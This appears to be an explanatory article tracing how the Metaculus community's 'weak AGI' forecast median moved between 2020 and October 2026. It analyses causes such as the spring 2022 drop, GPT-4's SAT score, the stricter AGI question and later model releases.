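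The figures up to 2023 come from people who wrote them down at the time. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, a news article published after GPT-4 came out, gives the value for early 2020, when only about 20 people had forecast. Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum post *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) noted the swings of 2020 and 2021. A blogger kept a running log through 2022 in *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022). A reply to Evan_Gaensbauer's *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* (2022) adds quartiles for April 2022. The figure for 24 March 2023 comes from Chris_Leong's forum post *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023). Later values come from dated copies of Anthony's question page and other Metaculus pages.

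| Date of forecast | Median | Lower to upper quartile |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| August 2020 | 2032 | |
| October 2021 | 2047 | |
| Spring 2022, before the drop | October 2042 | |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | |
| 20 April 2022 | 2032 | 2026 to 2044 |
| 19 June 2022 | 9 January 2029 | |
| 9 December 2022 | 30 October 2027 | |
| 24 March 2023, ten days after GPT-4 | A little over two years away | |
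| 2023, after GPT-4 | January 2026 | |
| 28 January 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 10 September 2025 to 5 October 2029 |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 28 December 2025 to 9 May 2030 |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 9 January 2026 to 5 June 2030 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | |
| February 2026 | 20 February 2028 | |
| March 2026 | 11 April 2028 | |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 11 November 2026 to March 2032 |
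| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029 |

Small differences in the table mean little. Five days after the copy of 30 October 2025, Anthony's page showed a median of 10 November 2027, more than three weeks later than the median in that copy.

### The drop of spring 2022

The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) that the median had drifted around the 2040s for about a year and then fallen to 2033 in a week. The drop coincided with three announcements: DALL-E 2, which draws pictures from descriptions; PaLM, a large language model; and Chinchilla, a paper suggesting that developers could get better models from the same computing power by training them differently. Alexander doubted that these were enough to justify the drop. They seemed no more important to him than GPT-3 or the first DALL-E, yet the expected wait had fallen from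 about 20 years to about 10.

Alexander also worried that the forecast had moved because of an information cascade, in which people in a small community change their minds because they see others doing so. Many of the people who forecast AI on Metaculus read LessWrong, where Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, had just announced that he expected AI to kill everyone fairly soon.

A commenter on *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* noticed that 60 new forecasters had joined the question within a few days, increasing the total by about 20%. That could have lowered the median by years even if no earlier forecaster had changed their mind, especially because recent forecasts count for more. The median was also volatile, moving from November 2032 to June 2032 in under three hours on 19 April, according to the blogger's log.

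The forecast's next three-year drop, from 2032 to early 2029, has a better explanation. In May 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could chat, caption images and play Atari games. One forecaster on the question said his main doubt had been whether researchers would ever be interested enough to try combining language and game playing in one system. Gato removed that doubt, and he moved his own date from 2034 to 2026.

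The size of the fall surprised Metaculus users. Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020) asked them to predict what date the site's best forecasters would, two years later, give for AGI. The 81 respondents settled on May 2035, with a lower quartile of May 2031. The answer turned out to be June 2030, although the respondents had been able to revise their forecasts until late April 2022.

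### How much the SAT score can explain

Between spring 2022 and the months after GPT-4's release, the median forecast fell by almost 17 years, from October 2042 to January 2026. About 15 years of that drop had happened by 9 December 2022, three months before OpenAI published GPT-4's SAT score. Some forecasters may have anticipated success on the SAT, but the score itself came too late to cause most of the drop.

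GPT-4's release looks more important when the drop in the forecast is measured as a share of the remaining wait. In December 2022 the median was almost five years away, and after GPT-4 it was between two and three. But OpenAI published the SAT score along with results on many other tests, and the public could try the model the same day. A commenter under Chris_Leong's post argued that most people had reacted to using the models, because direct access was the only way to tell a system that worked from one that was just hyped.

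The question's structure also limits the SAT criterion's effect. One system must pass all four tests, so the question can't resolve before the last test is passed. The following example uses invented chances of passing each test by a given date and assumes the tests are independent, so the chance of passing all four is the product of the individual chances.

| Invented case | SAT | Winograd | Turing | Atari | All four |
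|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 37% |
| SAT becomes certain | 1 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 38% |
| SAT becomes certain and Turing more likely | 1 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 49% |

Making the SAT certain adds about one percentage point. Raising the chance of passing the Turing test from 0.50 to 0.65 adds another 11.

The direct effect would be larger if forecasters had seriously doubted that AI would pass the SAT. With the 70% from Metaculus's older SAT question in place of 97%, the example starts at 27%, and certainty about the SAT adds 11 points. Few forecasters were probably still that doubtful in early 2023, after a year of rapid progress in language models, but nobody recorded the probabilities they gave each test.

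Independence is also unrealistic, because the same advances help with several of the tests. If any system able to pass the Turing test could also pass the other three, the chance of passing all four would be 50%, the same as for the Turing test alone, and certainty about the SAT would not raise it. But if the tests are related, success on one is evidence about the others. GPT-4 did well on the SAT, came close to the Winograd threshold and held a fluent conversation. The most likely explanation for the fall after its release is that forecasters became more optimistic about the harder tests, though this is an inference from the timing and the arithmetic.

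### A question with no SAT clause

Metaculus's stricter AGI question, number 5121, is a useful comparison because it does not include the SAT. It requires a system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio. The system must also assemble a model car, answer expert questions in many fields and write programs.

| Date of forecast | Weak-AGI median | Stricter question's median |
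|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022, before the drop | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| 20 April 2022 | 2032 | 2045 |
| 2023, after GPT-4 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| January and February 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 4 April 2030 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

Both forecasts moved sharply earlier between 2022 and 2023. The stricter question, which has no SAT clause, started with a later median, and that median moved about 26 years earlier. So a change in beliefs about AI in general probably moved both forecasts.

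Under Chris_Leong's post, a commenter fitted a straight line to the stricter question's history and found the expected date moving 5.5 years earlier per calendar year. At that rate, the expected date would match the current date in October 2025. Fitting only the data from 2022 onwards moved that point to 31 October 2023. Another commenter objected that the data also fitted a single steep drop in early 2022 followed by a nearly flat stretch. That description proved much more accurate, as Metaculus still showed a median of April 2030 in February 2025.

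But the dates on Metaculus do not form one consistent timeline. In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, casens (2021) asked how long superintelligence would take to follow weak AGI. A commenter pointed out in 2023 that the community's answer, 42.6 months, was much shorter than the gap between the weak and strict AGI forecasts. In October 2026 the answer was 28.1 months and the gap was 38 months, which would put superintelligence ahead of a system that could pass the stricter tests. Far fewer people had answered the superintelligence question, and medians from separate questions need not be consistent with each other.

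### The dates that passed

In May 2023 the forecast gave a 25% chance that a qualifying system would be announced by July 2024. One forum writer found it hard to imagine how a machine could pass the Turing test by then. A reader replied that GPT-5 could not be out before September 2024, so a qualifying system would have to come from another project or build on existing models. No such system had appeared by the end of July 2024, and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025.

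That miss is weak evidence against the forecasters, because events with a 25% chance should fail to happen three times out of four. The median dates forecast in 2023 have also passed, which is stronger evidence. The March 2023 median was mid-2025, and The Decoder's figure was January 2026. Since these are versions of the same forecast, they should count as one overly optimistic forecast rather than two.

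### Why the median moved later from 2025

In the 17 months between 28 January 2025 and 20 June 2026, the median forecast date moved about 18 months later, even as models were improving quickly. In every copy from that period, the median was 20 to 25 months after the copy's date.

The passage of time alone would have moved the forecast further. On Anthony's page in January 2025, a quarter of the probability lay before 10 September 2025 and half before 11 December 2026. Interpolating between those dates puts about 40% before 20 June 2026. A forecaster who learned only that the event had not happened by then would discard that 40% and rescale the rest, which moves the median to early 2029. The actual median was June 2028, so on this rough calculation other news had moved the forecast more than half a year earlier, only partly offsetting the effect of the time that had passed.

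For a while, forecasters also expected slower AI progress in general. According to FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, the Metaculus community and several well-known forecasters moved their AGI dates later during 2025, and only one person in its comparison moved earlier. But everyone in that comparison who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier, while the weak-AGI median moved later, from February to April 2028. The stricter question's median also moved slightly earlier between October 2025 and June 2026. So in early 2026, something specific to the weak-AGI question was probably keeping its forecast from moving earlier.

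Strict readings of the criteria are one possible explanation. Traders discussed them under *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a play-money market on Manifold. One trader bet against it because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system. Another expected every current language model to have SAT questions in its training data and doubted that a developer would remove them "just to satisfy some Metaculus criteria". For that trader, the training-data cap made the SAT clause an obstacle even though the models could do the mathematics. But strict readings were already familiar before 2025, so they explain why the forecast date was late better than why it moved. Forecasters may have taken them more seriously after GPT-4.5's success in a Turing test in March 2025 did not settle the question, but that is a guess.

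The pattern fits better with the fact that nobody has run the tests. A trader on the same market asked what would happen if nobody attempted the Loebner test and experts merely disagreed about whether a system would pass. The forecaster who changed his mind after Gato had once worried, similarly, that systems might become able to do the tasks long before anyone demonstrated them together. If the remaining obstacle is that nobody has bothered, another year of better models doesn't necessarily bring the date closer. With a constant 29% chance each year that somebody runs and passes the tests, the median would always be two years away.

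The June 2026 forecast was more spread out than that simple model implies. A constant yearly chance would put the quartiles 10 months and four years away, but they were about five months and almost six years away. Some forecasters apparently expected a qualifying announcement very soon, while others thought it might take many years.

Metaculus also lets users suggest and vote on "key factors", but these are a poor guide to what forecasters were thinking. On Anthony's page in October 2025, a Chinese war against Taiwan had 27 votes, an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna had 22, and a suggestion about reliable AI agents had one.

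### The return to 2027

Between June and October 2026, the weak-AGI median moved earlier by more than nine months, and the stricter question's median moved earlier by more than two years. By early December, Metaculus showed 15 April 2030 for the stricter question. Since both forecasts moved, the cause was probably news about AI rather than a more lenient view of the weak-AGI criteria.

The release of GPT-6 Astra in early September is the most obvious explanation for the change in the forecast, though the link is inferred from the timing. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, as saying that "AGI has arrived", though he gave no definition or test. It also cites Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an agent must explore unfamiliar environments and work out its goals without instructions. Astra scored 62.7%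 with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between steps. Those skills are closer to what *Montezuma's Revenge* requires than anything on the SAT, so the result could reasonably have made forecasters more optimistic about the Atari criterion.

On 26 October 2026, the lower quartile of the weak-AGI forecast was 23 September, more than a month in the past. Some of the probability on past dates may have come from users who had not updated their forecasts. But a past date can also be a sensible forecast, because the question uses the date of the announcement, not the date of the ruling. A forecaster who thought Astra would eventually qualify should have put probability on early September.
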